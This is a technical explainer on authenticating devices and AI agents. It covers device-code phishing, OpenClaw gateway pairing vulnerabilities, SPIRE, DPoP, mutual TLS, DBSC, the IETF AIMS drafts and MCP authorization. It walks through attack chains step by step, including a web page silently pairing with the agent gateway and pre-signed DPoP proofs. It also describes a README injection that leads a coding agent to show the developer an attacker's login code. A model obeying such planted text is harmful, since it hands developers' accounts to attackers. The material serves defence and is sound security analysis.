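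A company can lose this benefit if it also accepts proof that is easier to supply. Because some older devices cannot attest, the proposal lets a server accept other forms of proof instead, and an attacker would choose the easiest. Weeks and colleagues present this as a way to see how many devices can attest before a company requires attestation, which is sensible as long as the company does eventually require it.

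Failed attestations are also hard to interpret. The cause could be a network fault, an outage at Apple or a compromised device, and the server can learn about the failure only from the device itself. Whiteman advised against assuming that the device was compromised and suggested lowering its trust score, which could lead to an investigation or loss of access. In 2022 Apple allowed one new attestation per device every seven days, so a server could not check a suspicious laptop repeatedly.

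The certificate from step 7 stays valid after the device's condition changes, so a service that checks only the certificate won't detect that somebody has since turned off secure boot. Apple suggests shorter certificate lifetimes, revocation checks, or having each service look up the device's current state.

The certificate also does not identify a program. For certificates issued to running software, Weeks and colleagues advise using hardware attestation only to start the process, then giving the program its own identity, which it can keep when it moves to another machine. Some newer designs, such as AAuth, enrol agents rather than only the devices they run on.

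### Phishing the approval

An attacker who can't forge evidence can trick a person into approving the wrong device. In device-code phishing, the attacker does this through a login method that the IETF standardized in 2019 for televisions, command-line tools and other devices or software without a convenient browser.

In normal use, the method works as follows:

1. The television contacts the login provider and receives two codes. It keeps the long one and displays the short one.
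2. The user opens the provider's website on a phone, enters the short code and logs in.
3. The television has meanwhile been asking the provider, every few seconds, whether anyone has approved the long code. Once the user has, the provider sends it the access tokens.

The attacker performs the first step on their own computer and sends the short code to the victim, perhaps as the code for joining a meeting. When the victim enters it on the provider's real website and logs in, the provider sends the tokens to the attacker's computer. Checking the web address or using a passkey does not prevent this, because the victim is logging in to the right site. The standard includes a warning about this attack.

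In February 2025 Microsoft described a campaign by a group it calls Storm-2372, which had been using device codes since August 2024. The group built rapport with its targets on messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal, then sent them fake invitations to Teams meetings.

Microsoft soon reported that the attackers had begun requesting their codes in the name of Microsoft's Authentication Broker, a program that handles logins for other applications. The resulting token let them contact the device registration service, enrol their own device in the victim's organization and obtain a Primary Refresh Token for it. This gave them a lasting device identity from a single misused login, as in Mollema's attack on Windows Hello.

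Key attestation alone would not stop this, because the attacker's computer can have a genuine TPM, create a key in it and prove that the key cannot leave. The company's record would be correct except for whose computer it is. Accepting only devices listed in the company's purchase records would stop the enrollment. Microsoft also advises companies to block device-code logins wherever they don't need them. After an attack, administrators also have to find and remove the new device, since changing the victim's password does not remove it.

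Developers may be especially easy to trick, because command-line tools regularly ask them to copy a code into a browser. Text planted in a README could lead a coding agent to display an attacker's code and tell the developer that the agent can't continue until they enter it. The attacker would not need to run any software on the developer's laptop.

### How OpenClaw pairs a device

OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, has its own enrollment process, and security researchers found flaws in several of its steps in 2026. OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, manages the agent's conversations and settings and normally listens on loopback. Other devices can connect as operators, which control the gateway, or as nodes, which provide it with functions such as a camera or the ability to run commands.

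OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* sets out the connection process:

1. The client connects, and the gateway sends a nonce.
2. The client signs a message with its device key. The message contains the nonce, the device's identifier, the role and permissions (called scopes) that it requests, and any token it is presenting.
3. The gateway checks the signature. The device identifier is a fingerprint of the public key, so a client cannot claim another device's identifier without that device's private key.
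4. If the device is new, the gateway creates a pairing request for the owner to approve. Some connections qualify for automatic approval.
5. After approval, the gateway issues a device token for one role and the approved scopes. The client stores the token and uses it to reconnect.

The first connection also requires a secret that all clients share, either a password or a long random token. Rotating a token cannot give a device a role that was not approved during pairing. A client without administrator rights can replace or revoke only its own operator token.

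This is a sound design for proving possession of a key, and the signed list of scopes stops anyone from altering the request in transit. The serious flaws were mostly in the rules for skipping a check or an approval.

### A token that only had to be present

One of these flaws let a client skip pairing. OSV's *CVE-2026-28472* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, reports that the gateway skipped the device identity check if a request included a shared token. Versions before 2026.2.2 did this without checking whether the token was valid.

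The software was meant, roughly, to skip the device check only if the token was valid, but it skipped the check whenever a token was present. In vulnerable installations, an attacker who could reach the gateway could omit the device identity and possibly gain operator access. The flaw received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

### A web page that paired itself

Later in February, researchers at the security company Oasis found that a website could take control of OpenClaw through the developer's browser. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) describes the attack:

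1. The developer visits a malicious page while OpenClaw is running.
2. The page opens a WebSocket connection to the gateway, which browsers allowed for the reasons given earlier.
3. The page guesses the gateway's password. The gateway limited the rate of guesses from other machines but exempted loopback connections, so the page could make hundreds of guesses a second. The gateway did not log the failures.
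4. Once the page has the password, it registers as a new device. The gateway approves the pairing without asking anyone, because the connection came from loopback.
5. The page now has administrator rights. It can give the agent instructions, read its configuration and logs, and list its connected devices.

At that speed, a page could try a list of common passwords in under a second and a large dictionary in minutes. The researchers carried out the whole attack from an unrelated website without the user seeing any sign of it. They say an attacker could then have the agent search the developer's Slack messages for keys or run commands on any paired node.

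Oasis said the attack worked from any website the developer visited. OpenClaw's own advisory, which OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) reproduces, limits it to users who had chosen password authentication and had a guessable password. A page could not realistically guess a long random token. But the advisory confirms the rest of the attack chain, including the silent pairing.

OpenClaw released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within a day of the report. The gateway now checks the origin of a much wider range of browser connections, counts failed password guesses from browser pages toward a rate limit even on loopback, and no longer silently pairs web pages other than its own interface. Any one of these changes might have stopped Oasis's demonstration, but without the rate limit an attacker could still have guessed a weak password through any browser connection that passed the origin check.

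The fix applies only to browsers, and the gateway still pairs trusted local programs without asking.

### Faked locality and a lasting token

The third major flaw also involved trust in local connections. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-53817* (2026), a client on the network could make itself appear local while pairing through the Control UI, OpenClaw's web interface, and receive a lasting device token with administrator rights. The attacker needed access to the pairing page, so not every installation could be attacked from the internet. Version 2026.5.22 fixed the flaw.

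Pairing made the consequences worse because it turned temporary access into lasting access. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the fuller advisory, explains that the attacker's device token would keep working until the owner removed the paired device, even if the owner suspected misuse and replaced the shared gateway token.

The public descriptions do not establish how an attacker pretended to be local. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53817* suggests that the attacker added web headers naming 127.0.0.1 as the sender, and that the fix introduced a rule against this. But SecureLayer7 derived its example attack from the documentation, and OpenClaw had already documented such a rule in early May, before the fixed version. The explanation remains a guess, though it may be partly right, for instance if the software did not apply the rule everywhere.

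Smaller flaws affected other steps of the sequence:

- Approval: GitLab's *GHSA-xr4f-mjxj-w6w5* (2026) reports that people who were allowed to send the agent chat commands could create pairing codes, although they did not own the agent or have permission to pair devices.
- Registration: a paired node could reconnect with a longer list of commands, including ones that run programs, without new approval, as GitLab's *GHSA-5wj5-87vq-39xm* (2026) records.
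- Limits on the credential: before version 2026.4.25, a device could pair again with an empty list of scopes and get back broader access than intended, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53852*.
- Revocation: OSV's *CVE-2026-53843* (2026) describes a device that could use a surviving session to regain node access after the owner had revoked it.

None of these attacks required breaking a signature.

### The pairing rules in late 2026

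The gateway documentation stored in September 2026 still centred automatic approval on direct loopback connections. Connections from the same machine that arrived over the local network counted as remote and required approval. OpenClaw's *Node pairing*, as it stood in November, gives fuller rules:

| How the device connects | What the gateway does by default |
|---|---|
| Trusted program on the same machine, over loopback | Approves the first pairing, and later requests for more roles or scopes, without a prompt |
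| Over loopback, with headers showing that a proxy forwarded the request | Requires the owner's approval |
| As a new node on a private network | Checks the device's key over SSH and approves an exact match; otherwise requires approval |
| With a setup link from an administrator | Approves the device and the first commands it declares |
| Other remote connections | Requires approval within five minutes |

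The SSH check is the most convincing of the automatic rules. The gateway logs in to the machine the request came from, runs a command that prints the device's identity, and compares the identifier and public key with those in the request. Another computer on the same network cannot pass by sharing an address. The check works only if the owner has already set up SSH access to that machine, so trust in the new key depends on an older one.

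A setup link contains a single-use token that expires after ten minutes. If the gateway uses its own TLS certificate, the link usually includes the certificate's fingerprint so the new device can check that it has reached the right gateway. The link may approve many capabilities at once, including running system commands if the device offers to. By default, the device's own settings allow every such command without a prompt. Revoking the link later does not remove the device.

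OpenClaw deliberately trusts loopback connections, including those that arrive through an SSH tunnel, on the grounds that anyone with ordinary SSH access can already read the shared gateway token. That reasoning fails for SSH accounts that can only forward connections, and on a Mac with several users. In these cases, the owner can set `autoApproveLocal` to false so that every new device needs explicit approval.

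If the developer's agent were OpenClaw, the install script would count as a local program. It could read the shared token from the configuration file, create its own key and pair without a prompt. Even with automatic approval turned off, the script could probably use the developer's file access to approve its own request with the owner's saved credentials, or to change the database of paired devices directly.

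Automatic pairing also used to add a useless entry to the list of paired devices each time a program ran in a temporary folder, because the program created a new key on every run. The gateway now removes old entries of this kind when it silently approves a new one. This gives an owner looking for an intruder's device a shorter list to check, but the owner still has to recognize which entries belong there.

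### The stolen device key

In early 2026 the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had copied a victim's OpenClaw files. These included `device.json`, which held the device's public and private keys in readable form, and `openclaw.json`, which held the shared gateway token. The malware also took files containing the agent's instructions and its notes on the user.

The infostealer that Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* presented as an attack on OpenClaw had no OpenClaw-specific code. It searched the computer for files with promising names and types, and picked up the OpenClaw folder that way. Hudson Rock expected infostealer developers to add dedicated OpenClaw modules, much as they had for Chrome.

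Hudson Rock warned that the thief could use the stolen key to sign messages as the victim's device and possibly get past device checks. It documented the theft but did not report that anyone had used the key. The thief would also need to reach the gateway, which by default accepts connections only from the victim's own machine. If the owner had opened the gateway to the internet, the stolen files might have been enough to connect as a device the owner had already approved.

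Secure hardware would have prevented the theft of the private key. The malware could still have copied `device.json`, but another computer could not have used the file to sign as the device.

The hardware would not have protected the gateway token or the agent's notes, which were in separate files. It also would not have stopped malware running on the victim's computer from requesting signatures, unless each signature needed a touch or a PIN.

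Such malware could also have ignored the protected key and enrolled a new one. The thief could create a key pair elsewhere and have the malware pass the pairing messages to the gateway over loopback. If the malware included the shared token from `openclaw.json`, the gateway would treat the request as local and might approve it without a prompt. OpenClaw's documented pairing rules don't require evidence that a new key is in secure hardware, and the thief could supply that evidence anyway with their own TPM. The owner would then have to find and remove the extra device, because replacing the shared token would leave its device token valid.

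## Short-lived tokens and tokens bound to a key (from the 2010s)

OpenClaw's device tokens keep working until the owner removes the device, so a stolen token can give an attacker lasting access. In the 2010s, companies with thousands of servers began to move away from lasting credentials by giving each running program, or workload, its own identity and credentials that expire within hours or minutes.

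### The first secret

A program that fetches its credentials from a server has to authenticate to that server, which seems to require another credential. Developers often put that credential in a configuration file, but a thief who copies the file can then fetch the others. Moving it to a password vault doesn't help much, because the program then needs a password for the vault. Security engineers call this the "secret zero" problem.

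The usual solution relies on whatever started the program. A cloud provider keeps track of the virtual machines it has launched, and a kernel keeps track of the processes it is running, so both can confirm the identity of a program that has no secret yet. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2025) describes how programs on cloud and container platforms get credentials for outside services without managing long-lived secrets themselves.

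SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for workload identities, and SPIRE is the best-known software that implements it. A SPIFFE identifier, such as `spiffe://example.com/release-service`, looks like a web address. Here `example.com` is the trust domain, meaning all the programs that one authority issues identities to. SPIRE consists of a central server and a local program on each machine. Its documentation calls the local program an agent, but it involves no AI model, so "local SPIRE service" is a clearer name.

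Suppose the company moves the tool service from the developer's laptop to a Linux server, where it runs under an account called `release`. It would get its identity like this:

1. An administrator registers the tool service with the central server. The entry contains a SPIFFE identifier, the machine the program should run on, and a list of selectors, which are facts that the caller must match. Examples are `unix:user:release`, `unix:path:/opt/release/service` and a SHA-256 hash of the program file.
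2. The local SPIRE service starts and proves which machine it is on. On a cloud server, it can present an identity document that the cloud provider has signed. On a physical machine, it can use a TPM, or a single-use token from an administrator.
3. The central server gives the local service a certificate of its own and the entries for that machine.
4. The tool service connects to the local service through a Unix socket and requests an identity. It presents no password or key.
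5. The local service asks the kernel for the caller's process number, user and group. It can then look up the path of the program file and compute its hash.
6. If the caller matches every selector in an entry, the local service gives it a private key and a certificate for that entry's identifier.
7. The certificate lasts one hour by default. The local service replaces it about halfway through and sends the tool service the new one.

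SPIRE therefore replaces the first secret with trust in the machine's kernel and in whoever attests the machine. The single-use token in step 2 is still a secret, but a thief has to use it before the real machine does.

A program can also request a signed token in place of a certificate. This is a bearer token that lasts five minutes by default.

The selectors have the same weaknesses as other kernel data about callers, and SPIRE looks up the path and hash only if an administrator turns this on. On the laptop, where the tool service and the install script share an account and a copy of Node, the user, path and hash would all match, and SPIRE would give the script the tool service's certificate and private key. On the server, the two run under separate accounts, so the user is enough to tell them apart.

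### The arithmetic of lifetime

If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its lifetime *L*, the time it has left is equally likely to be anything from zero to *L*, and averages *L*/2. A 60-minute token has 30 minutes left on average, and a 90-day npm token has 45 days, 2,160 times as long.

This assumes that the program uses each token until it expires. SPIRE replaces certificates halfway through their lifetime, so the current one always has between *L*/2 and *L* left, or 3*L*/4 on average (45 minutes for a one-hour certificate). Early replacement gives the thief a little longer, but it also lets programs keep working through a 30-minute outage of the central server.

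A token's lifetime, *L*, matters most when there is a delay between theft and misuse. If the program uses the token until it expires, the chance that a stolen copy still works after a delay *D* is 1 − *D*/*L*, or zero once *D* exceeds *L*.

| Delay before the thief uses the token | 60-minute token | 90-day token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 92% | Over 99% |
| 30 minutes | 50% | Over 99% |
| 1 day | 0% | 99% |
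| 30 days | 0% | 67% |

Short lifetimes thus protect well when a token ends up in an old log file or backup, or when an infostealer's operator sells it weeks later. They give almost no protection against the install script, which could publish a malicious release within seconds.

A thief who stays on the host can also keep requesting new tokens. If the thief stays for a time *S* and the last token has a remaining life *R*, the total exposure is

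exposure = *S* + *R*

*R* can be as long as *L* if the thief requests a token just before leaving. With 60-minute tokens, a script that runs for ten minutes can give its author up to 70 minutes of access. Malware that remains for 30 days gives up to 30 days and one hour, and cutting the token's lifetime to five minutes would remove only 55 minutes. The damage can outlast the access, since a malicious release stays on npm until someone removes it.

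### How DPoP ties a token to a key

Binding a token to a private key can make a stolen copy useless before it expires. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) standardized one method in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (RFC 9449). It works with ordinary web requests and needs no certificates. The client (the program that uses the token) signs a short statement called a proof for each request.

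Suppose that the npm registry accepted DPoP tokens and the credential broker held the key.

1. The broker creates a key pair. It requests a token from the authorization server (the service that issues tokens) and includes a proof signed with the new key.
2. The authorization server checks the proof and puts a thumbprint of the public key in the token.
3. To publish a release, the broker signs a new proof and sends it to the registry with the token.
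4. The registry checks the proof's signature with the public key inside it, then checks that this key has the thumbprint in the token.

An attacker can sign a proof with their own key, but that key's thumbprint won't match the one bound to the token. The remaining fields restrict where and when someone can use a genuine proof.

| Field | Contents | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jkt`, in the token | SHA-256 thumbprint of the client's public key | Using the token with another key |
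| `jwk`, in the proof | The public key itself | None by itself; the server needs it to check the signature |
| `htm` | The request's method, such as GET or PUT | Turning permission to read into permission to write |
| `htu` | The address, without the query string | Sending the proof to another server or another part of the same one |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using an old proof |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Using the same proof twice |
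| `ath` | SHA-256 hash of the token | Using the proof with a different token |
| `nonce` | A recent value from the server | Using a proof signed long before |

Some of these depend on the server. The `jti` field prevents a second use only if the server stores the identifiers it has seen, which RFC 9449 allows but does not require. The nonce is also optional. A server that requires one rejects the first request and returns a nonce, and the client signs a new proof that includes it.

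A DPoP proof does not cover the body of a request or most of its headers. When npm's client publishes a package, it sends the release in the body. Someone who could alter the request in transit, for instance at a company proxy that decrypts traffic, could replace the release without invalidating the proof.

DPoP also does not require secure hardware, so the broker's key may be in a file that the install script can copy.

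Identity products such as Okta and Keycloak support DPoP. The AT Protocol, which the social network Bluesky runs on, requires both DPoP and server nonces for every application that logs users in with OAuth.

### Proofs signed in advance

Even if the broker's key is in a TPM, the install script may be able to get signatures from it. The script can then exploit the fact that the client chooses the time in `iat`:

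1. The script copies the current token, which has 40 minutes left.
2. It has the TPM sign 40 proofs for npm's publishing address, dated one minute apart. Each has a new `jti` and the hash of the stolen token.
3. It sends the token and the proofs to its author and exits.
4. The author publishes a release from another computer at any time in the next 40 minutes, using whichever proof has the right date.

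The server can't stop this by recording old identifiers, because each proof is new to it. Mollema's attack on Windows similarly collected temporary keys for later use.

The `ath` field does limit the damage, because the script can't know the hash of a token that doesn't exist yet and so can't sign proofs for using it. The script could sign proofs for new token requests in advance, since those have no `ath`, but its author would then need fresh proofs to use any token that came back. So in the worst case, a DPoP token without a server nonce gives the thief the same *R* as a bearer token.

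With a nonce, the thief can prepare proofs only for nonces the server has already issued. If the server accepts each nonce for five minutes, the thief can use those proofs for at most five minutes after losing access to the key, even if the token is valid for much longer. RFC 9449 describes the problem and recommends nonces as a defence. A service that uses DPoP to protect against code running as the same user loses much of the benefit if it omits the nonce.

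### Mutual TLS

Mutual TLS, an older method, ties tokens to the encrypted connection. The client and server both present certificates, and the client signs a summary of the connection's opening messages. Those messages include random values from both sides, so an attacker cannot prepare the signature in advance.

Campbell, Bradley and colleagues (2020) specified how to use mutual TLS with tokens in RFC 8705. The authorization server puts a SHA-256 hash of the client's certificate in the token. When the client presents the token to a service, the service checks that the certificate on the connection has the same hash. The client signs once per connection, and the encryption then protects everything it sends, including the body of each request.

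The method works well between servers, and SPIFFE certificates suit it. But each token is tied to one certificate, so a client needs a new token whenever its certificate is replaced. With SPIRE's default settings, that happens about every half hour.

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft of recommended practice for agents, that proxies, load balancers and API gateways often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the service at the far end receives the proxy's identity instead of the client's. Signatures on individual requests can pass through these systems.

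A thief with enough access may also get around the signature. TLS lets a client resume an earlier session with a stored secret instead of signing again. If a service allows this for clients with certificates, malware that copies the secret from the client's memory can resume the session from another computer.

### Device Bound Session Credentials

Chrome's Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) use a key only to renew a cookie, so a website can leave most of its software unchanged.

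1. When the user logs in, the website asks the browser to start a protected session and sends a challenge.
2. Chrome creates a key pair for that session in the computer's secure hardware, signs the challenge and sends the public key.
3. The website stores the public key and sets a cookie that lasts, for example, ten minutes.
4. When the cookie expires, Chrome holds back requests that need it, gets a new challenge and signs it. The website checks the signature and sets a new cookie.

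A thief who copies a ten-minute cookie at a random moment has five minutes on average to use it. Google accepted this risk partly because a TPM signature can take a noticeable fraction of a second, which is too slow to sign each of the hundreds of requests a web page may make.

| | DPoP | Mutual TLS | DBSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the server knows the right key | Thumbprint in the token | Certificate hash in the token | Public key stored at login |
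| When the client signs | Every request | Every new connection | Every cookie renewal |
| What the signature covers | Method, address, time and token | The opening of the connection, which then protects all traffic | The website's challenge |
| A copied token or cookie without the key | Useless | Useless | Works until it expires |
| Where it is available | Some identity products and web services | Mostly banking and server-to-server traffic | Chrome on Windows and macOS, on participating websites |

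DBSC does not help if malware controls the browser during login, because the malware can then register its own key. The website can't detect this from the key, because Chrome does not send the website a hardware attestation. Leaving it out protects users from tracking. A proposed version for companies would tie the session to a device key that the company registered earlier.

Google reported in April 2026 that session theft had fallen significantly among the sessions DBSC protected in an early rollout. Google gave no rate, so it's hard to know how much of the drop came from DBSC and how much from thieves moving to unprotected sessions. DBSC works only in browsers, so a command-line agent would need something like DPoP with a hardware key to get similar protection.

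### What the formal analyses assume

Researchers have used mathematical models to prove that some of these protocols are secure, and they found several attacks while doing so. Much of this work concerns FAPI, a strict version of OAuth for banks and other high-risk services. FAPI 2.0 requires every access token to be bound to a key through either DPoP or mutual TLS.

Fett, Hosseyni and Küsters (2019), in *An Extensive Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID Financial-grade API*, modelled the first edition. They represented browsers, servers and network attackers as interacting processes and tried to prove that an attacker could never reach an honest user's account. One of the attacks they found shows how a thief can use a key-bound token without the key:

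1. The attacker obtains a victim's bank token, which is bound to the key of an honest budgeting service.
2. The attacker opens their own account with the budgeting service and links it to an authorization server that they control.
3. That server gives the budgeting service the stolen token as if it belonged to the attacker's account.
4. The budgeting service presents the token to the bank with a valid proof of its key, and shows the victim's data to the attacker.

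The budgeting service is a confused deputy here, because it proves that it holds its key while presenting a token that somebody else chose. Fett and colleagues proposed that the service also identify to the bank the authorization server that supplied the token, so that the bank can reject a mismatch.

In *Formal Security Analysis of the OpenID FAPI 2.0*, Hosseyni, Küsters and Würtele (2024) analysed the second edition while its developers were still writing it. They again found attacks, including the replay of captured DPoP proofs, and worked with the developers on fixes. They then proved the corrected protocol secure.

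Like most such proofs, theirs assumes that the cryptography is unbreakable and that an honest client keeps its private key secret and uses it only as the protocol specifies. The laptop can violate this last assumption even if the key never leaves its TPM. If it signs 40 future proofs for an install script, it isn't following the protocol, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The nonce protects against this case, but the theorem can't show how well.

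The same researchers later found a flaw in a related kind of signature. Clients often authenticate to an authorization server with an assertion, a signed statement that names its intended recipient. *Audience Injection Attacks* (2025) showed that a dishonest authorization server could list an honest server's address in its own configuration. Some clients would then sign an assertion naming the honest server but send it to the dishonest one, which could use it to impersonate those clients. The IETF has been revising the standard so that such an assertion names only the authorization server's unique identifier.

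### Agents as workloads

Kasselman and colleagues argue that developers do not need new protocols to identify AI agents. They define an agent as a workload that repeatedly interacts with a language model and a set of tools, and describe how developers could identify it using existing standards. They call their conceptual model an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS).

In the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, each agent has exactly one identifier, which can be a SPIFFE identifier. Its credentials tie this identifier to a cryptographic key and have an explicit expiry time. Before issuing or renewing them, the system can check the agent's software, machine and configuration. The draft calls static API keys an antipattern because they are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to an identity or a cryptographic key. It recommends but does not require secure hardware for private keys.

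The agent can then authenticate with mutual TLS or by signing each message. For signed messages, AIMS relies on two methods from WIMSE, the IETF working group on workload identity:

- A Workload Proof Token resembles a DPoP proof. It names the recipient and contains an expiry time, a unique identifier and a hash of the agent's identity token.
- WIMSE's version of HTTP Message Signatures covers the method, the address and a hash of the body. If the npm registry checked such a signature, a proxy could not swap the release without invalidating it.

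Neither ties the signature to the underlying connection, so Kasselman and colleagues warn that attackers may relay or replay messages. They list short lifetimes, nonces and restrictions on the recipient as typical defences.

AIMS uses OAuth for authorization. When an agent acts for a user, the access token names the agent in one field and the user in another. A tool that needs to call a further service should exchange the token for a new one, because forwarding the original makes theft more damaging. If the user clicks "Allow" in the agent's own window, the agent still has to obtain a grant from the authorization server, because the click alone does not count as authorization.

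The draft prohibits giving the language model access to any credentials, so that planted text cannot make the model reveal them. Yaron Sheffer, a participant in the working group, had requested this rule in a June review. Bu (2026) quotes the review in full in *Re*, a reply on the group's mailing list, and suggests going further by putting keys and token requests behind a separate component that can refuse the model's requests.

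A model that follows the planted README can still request a release, and the install script can look for credentials without the model.

#### The draft's standing

The third revision appeared on 6 July 2026. By 9 September the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a new document, `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`. Adoption makes it an official project of the group but not a finished standard.

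The group had disagreed in July about whether to adopt the draft. According to IETF minutes, one participant opposed adoption at that stage because the draft conflated definitions, and another did not believe that all agents are workloads. Several others supported adoption, including a co-author from OpenAI.

The minutes also record a problem with sub-agents, which often use the credentials of the agent that started them, so services attribute every request to that first agent. One participant asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of possession. Sharing can be easy on a single machine, because a sub-agent running under the same account can often get signatures from the same key.

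Parts of the approach are already in use. Lombardo, who co-wrote the draft, defends it in *Assembly Required* and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake all let customers' programs log in with workload identities instead of static API keys. The three implementations differ, and a chair of the WIMSE group suggested in July that the group look into this.

### The Workload Authorization Grant

Those logins let a customer's program call an AI company. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) covers the opposite direction, where a customer's agents are hosted by an AI company and need to call other services.

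Carleton, who works at Anthropic, points out that a company may have a separate agent for every chat channel or code repository. The employees who create these agents usually can't issue credentials for the services the agents will use, so in practice all of a company's agents share one credential. The services then can't distinguish one agent's actions from another's.

The proposal removes the need to register each agent:

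1. Once, an administrator at the company tells a service's authorization server to trust the AI platform's issuer for that company. The platform must use a separate issuer for each customer.
2. An employee creates an agent on the platform, which gives it a permanent identifier.
3. When the agent needs access, the platform signs an assertion containing the agent's identifier, the intended recipient, an expiry time, a unique identifier for the assertion, and properties such as the agent's groups and roles.
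4. The agent presents the assertion. The authorization server checks the signature with the issuer's published key and returns a short-lived access token, even if it has never encountered this agent before.
5. The service decides what the agent may do from rules that an administrator has written about those properties.

To retire an agent, the platform stops signing assertions for it. The agent can then keep access for at most the lifetime of its last assertion plus that of the access token obtained with it. Carleton's example assertion lasts five minutes, so if the access token lasted an hour, the agent could keep access for up to 65 minutes. There is no signal yet to tell the authorization server that an agent has been permanently retired.

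The assertion is a bearer credential. In the simplest setup, the authorization server doesn't authenticate the program that presents it, so a thief with a copy could exchange it for an access token. Carleton leaves proof of possession as a "TODO" and lists two options: binding the access token to a key, or having each agent sign with its own key.

An Anthropic employee wrote the document, but it states that it is exploratory and does not represent the company's position or roadmap. Most of its sections, including the one on security, are placeholders. According to the tracker entry for Carleton, the first version, dated 3 August 2026, was an individual submission that no IETF group had adopted.

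### Servers and laptops

Workload identity works best when an organization writes a program, deploys it and controls the machine. In the June review, Sheffer called the model a good fit for home-grown workloads but much less suitable for agents that a company buys or rents. The buyer may be unable to attest such an agent or issue credentials to it. The July revision of AIMS did not address the objection. Carleton's proposal covers these agents only when a platform hosts them and they act on their own behalf.

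That proposal doesn't cover the developer's coding agent, both because the agent runs on the developer's own laptop and because it acts for the developer. The laptop also lacks most of what makes workload identity informative on a server: separate accounts for each program, software that changes only when someone deploys a new version, and a cloud provider that can vouch for the machine.

The closest thing to a reply came at a June meeting, where one of the draft's co-authors suggested that device management software could check the condition of end users' machines before they receive credentials, according to the minutes in IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026). Lombardo makes the same suggestion. This would let a company refuse credentials to a laptop that lacks security updates or disk encryption. However, the check identifies the laptop and not the calling program, so an install script on a well-managed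 laptop would pass it too.

A company could also run the agent in a container, which SPIRE can recognize and give its own identity. But the install script would share that identity because it would also run inside the container, just as it would run inside a confidential VM.

npm's own use of workload identity avoids the laptop altogether. With trusted publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, an automated job on GitHub or GitLab presents a signed token that names its repository and workflow, and npm returns a short-lived credential for publishing the package. GitHub can vouch for the job because it started the job on a machine it controls. When the feature launched, npm accepted only jobs on machines hosted by the platform, not on a company's own.

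With this method, the developer's laptop would hold no publishing token for the install script to steal. The script might still find the developer's Git credentials, push a malicious change and start the publishing job, unless the repository required someone to approve the change.

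## How tool servers for AI agents identify callers (from 2024)

After the publishing token is moved off the laptop, the developer of the laptop's tool service still has to decide whose requests it should carry out. If the service uses MCP, the developer can look to the protocol's rules. Anthropic launched MCP in November 2024 without requiring callers to authenticate, and each of the four revisions since has changed the rules.

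### From a local subprocess to OAuth

According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which now hosts the protocol, MCP was designed for a single AI application exchanging messages with a local server process. The application starts the server as a subprocess and communicates with it over standard input and output (stdio), the pipes that connect a program to whatever launched it. In this setup, there is little need to identify the caller. That need became pressing once developers put servers on networks, where anyone who can reach the address can send a request.

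*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first four versions of the rules. The last row of the table comes from the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes*.

| Version | Main changes for callers |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No required authentication, even for remote servers |
| March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 for servers reached over HTTP; clients may register themselves automatically |
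| June 2025 | Clients must say which server a token is for, and servers must check |
| November 2025 | Clients preferably identify themselves by the web address of a document they publish |
| July 2026 | No more sessions or opening handshake; automatic registration deprecated |

The November 2025 changelog for the Model Context Protocol (2025) also clarified that HTTP servers must refuse requests with an invalid Origin header. This check helps protect against hostile web pages.

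Authorization is still optional in the current text, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*. For servers that support it, the rule depends on the connection. Those reached over HTTP should use OAuth, while those started as subprocesses should instead take credentials from their environment. Over HTTP, the process works like this:

1. The client (the part of the agent runtime that connects to the server) sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a document naming its authorization server.
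2. The client gives the authorization server a client ID.
3. The client picks a random secret *v* and computes *c* = SHA-256(*v*). It opens the authorization server's login page in the user's browser, and includes *c* and the address of the MCP server it wants to use.
4. The user logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser to the client's callback address with a short-lived code.
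5. The client exchanges the code and *v* for an access token. The authorization server checks that SHA-256(*v*) = *c*, so a program that intercepted only the code cannot use it. This check is called PKCE.
6. The client sends the token with every request. The server must check that the token was issued for it and must not pass it on to another service.

This bearer token shows that a user approved some client, but it is weaker evidence of which client the user approved. A program on a user's machine can rarely keep a secret from other programs on it, so the client ID is little more than a name. The install script could go through these steps using the coding agent's ID and a localhost callback, and the developer would see a familiar name on the approval page. Zhou and colleagues note that the specification recommends an extra warning when all of a client's callbacks are on localhost.

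Since July 2026, clients should also state their name in each request. This helps with logs, but any program can send any name.

### What a subprocess assumes about its parent

Environment variables are named values that a program receives from the process that starts it. The rule for subprocesses assumes that the parent process is the rightful caller, that it is allowed to choose the server's credentials, and that nobody else can read them.

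The first of these assumptions is often reasonable. Normally only the parent process holds the other end of the pipes, so the install script cannot connect to them as it can to a loopback port. If the runtime on the developer's laptop started the tool service as a subprocess, the script would lose its most direct route to the service.

The script could still start its own copy of the tool service and become that copy's parent. The copy would need credentials to do anything useful, but users commonly put these in the agent's configuration file, which the script can read. On Linux, a program can usually also read the environment of another process under the same account. The script may already have the credentials in its own environment, since a child process inherits its parent's environment by default. If the developer set a token in the terminal before starting the agent, that token may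 pass through the runtime, the shell and npm to the install script.

The rule also fails if someone uses a bridge program to make a stdio server available over a network. The bridge becomes the parent process, so the server treats everyone who can reach the bridge as the same caller. Similarly, when an agent runtime passes on calls from several sub-agents through one pipe, the server treats them all as one caller.

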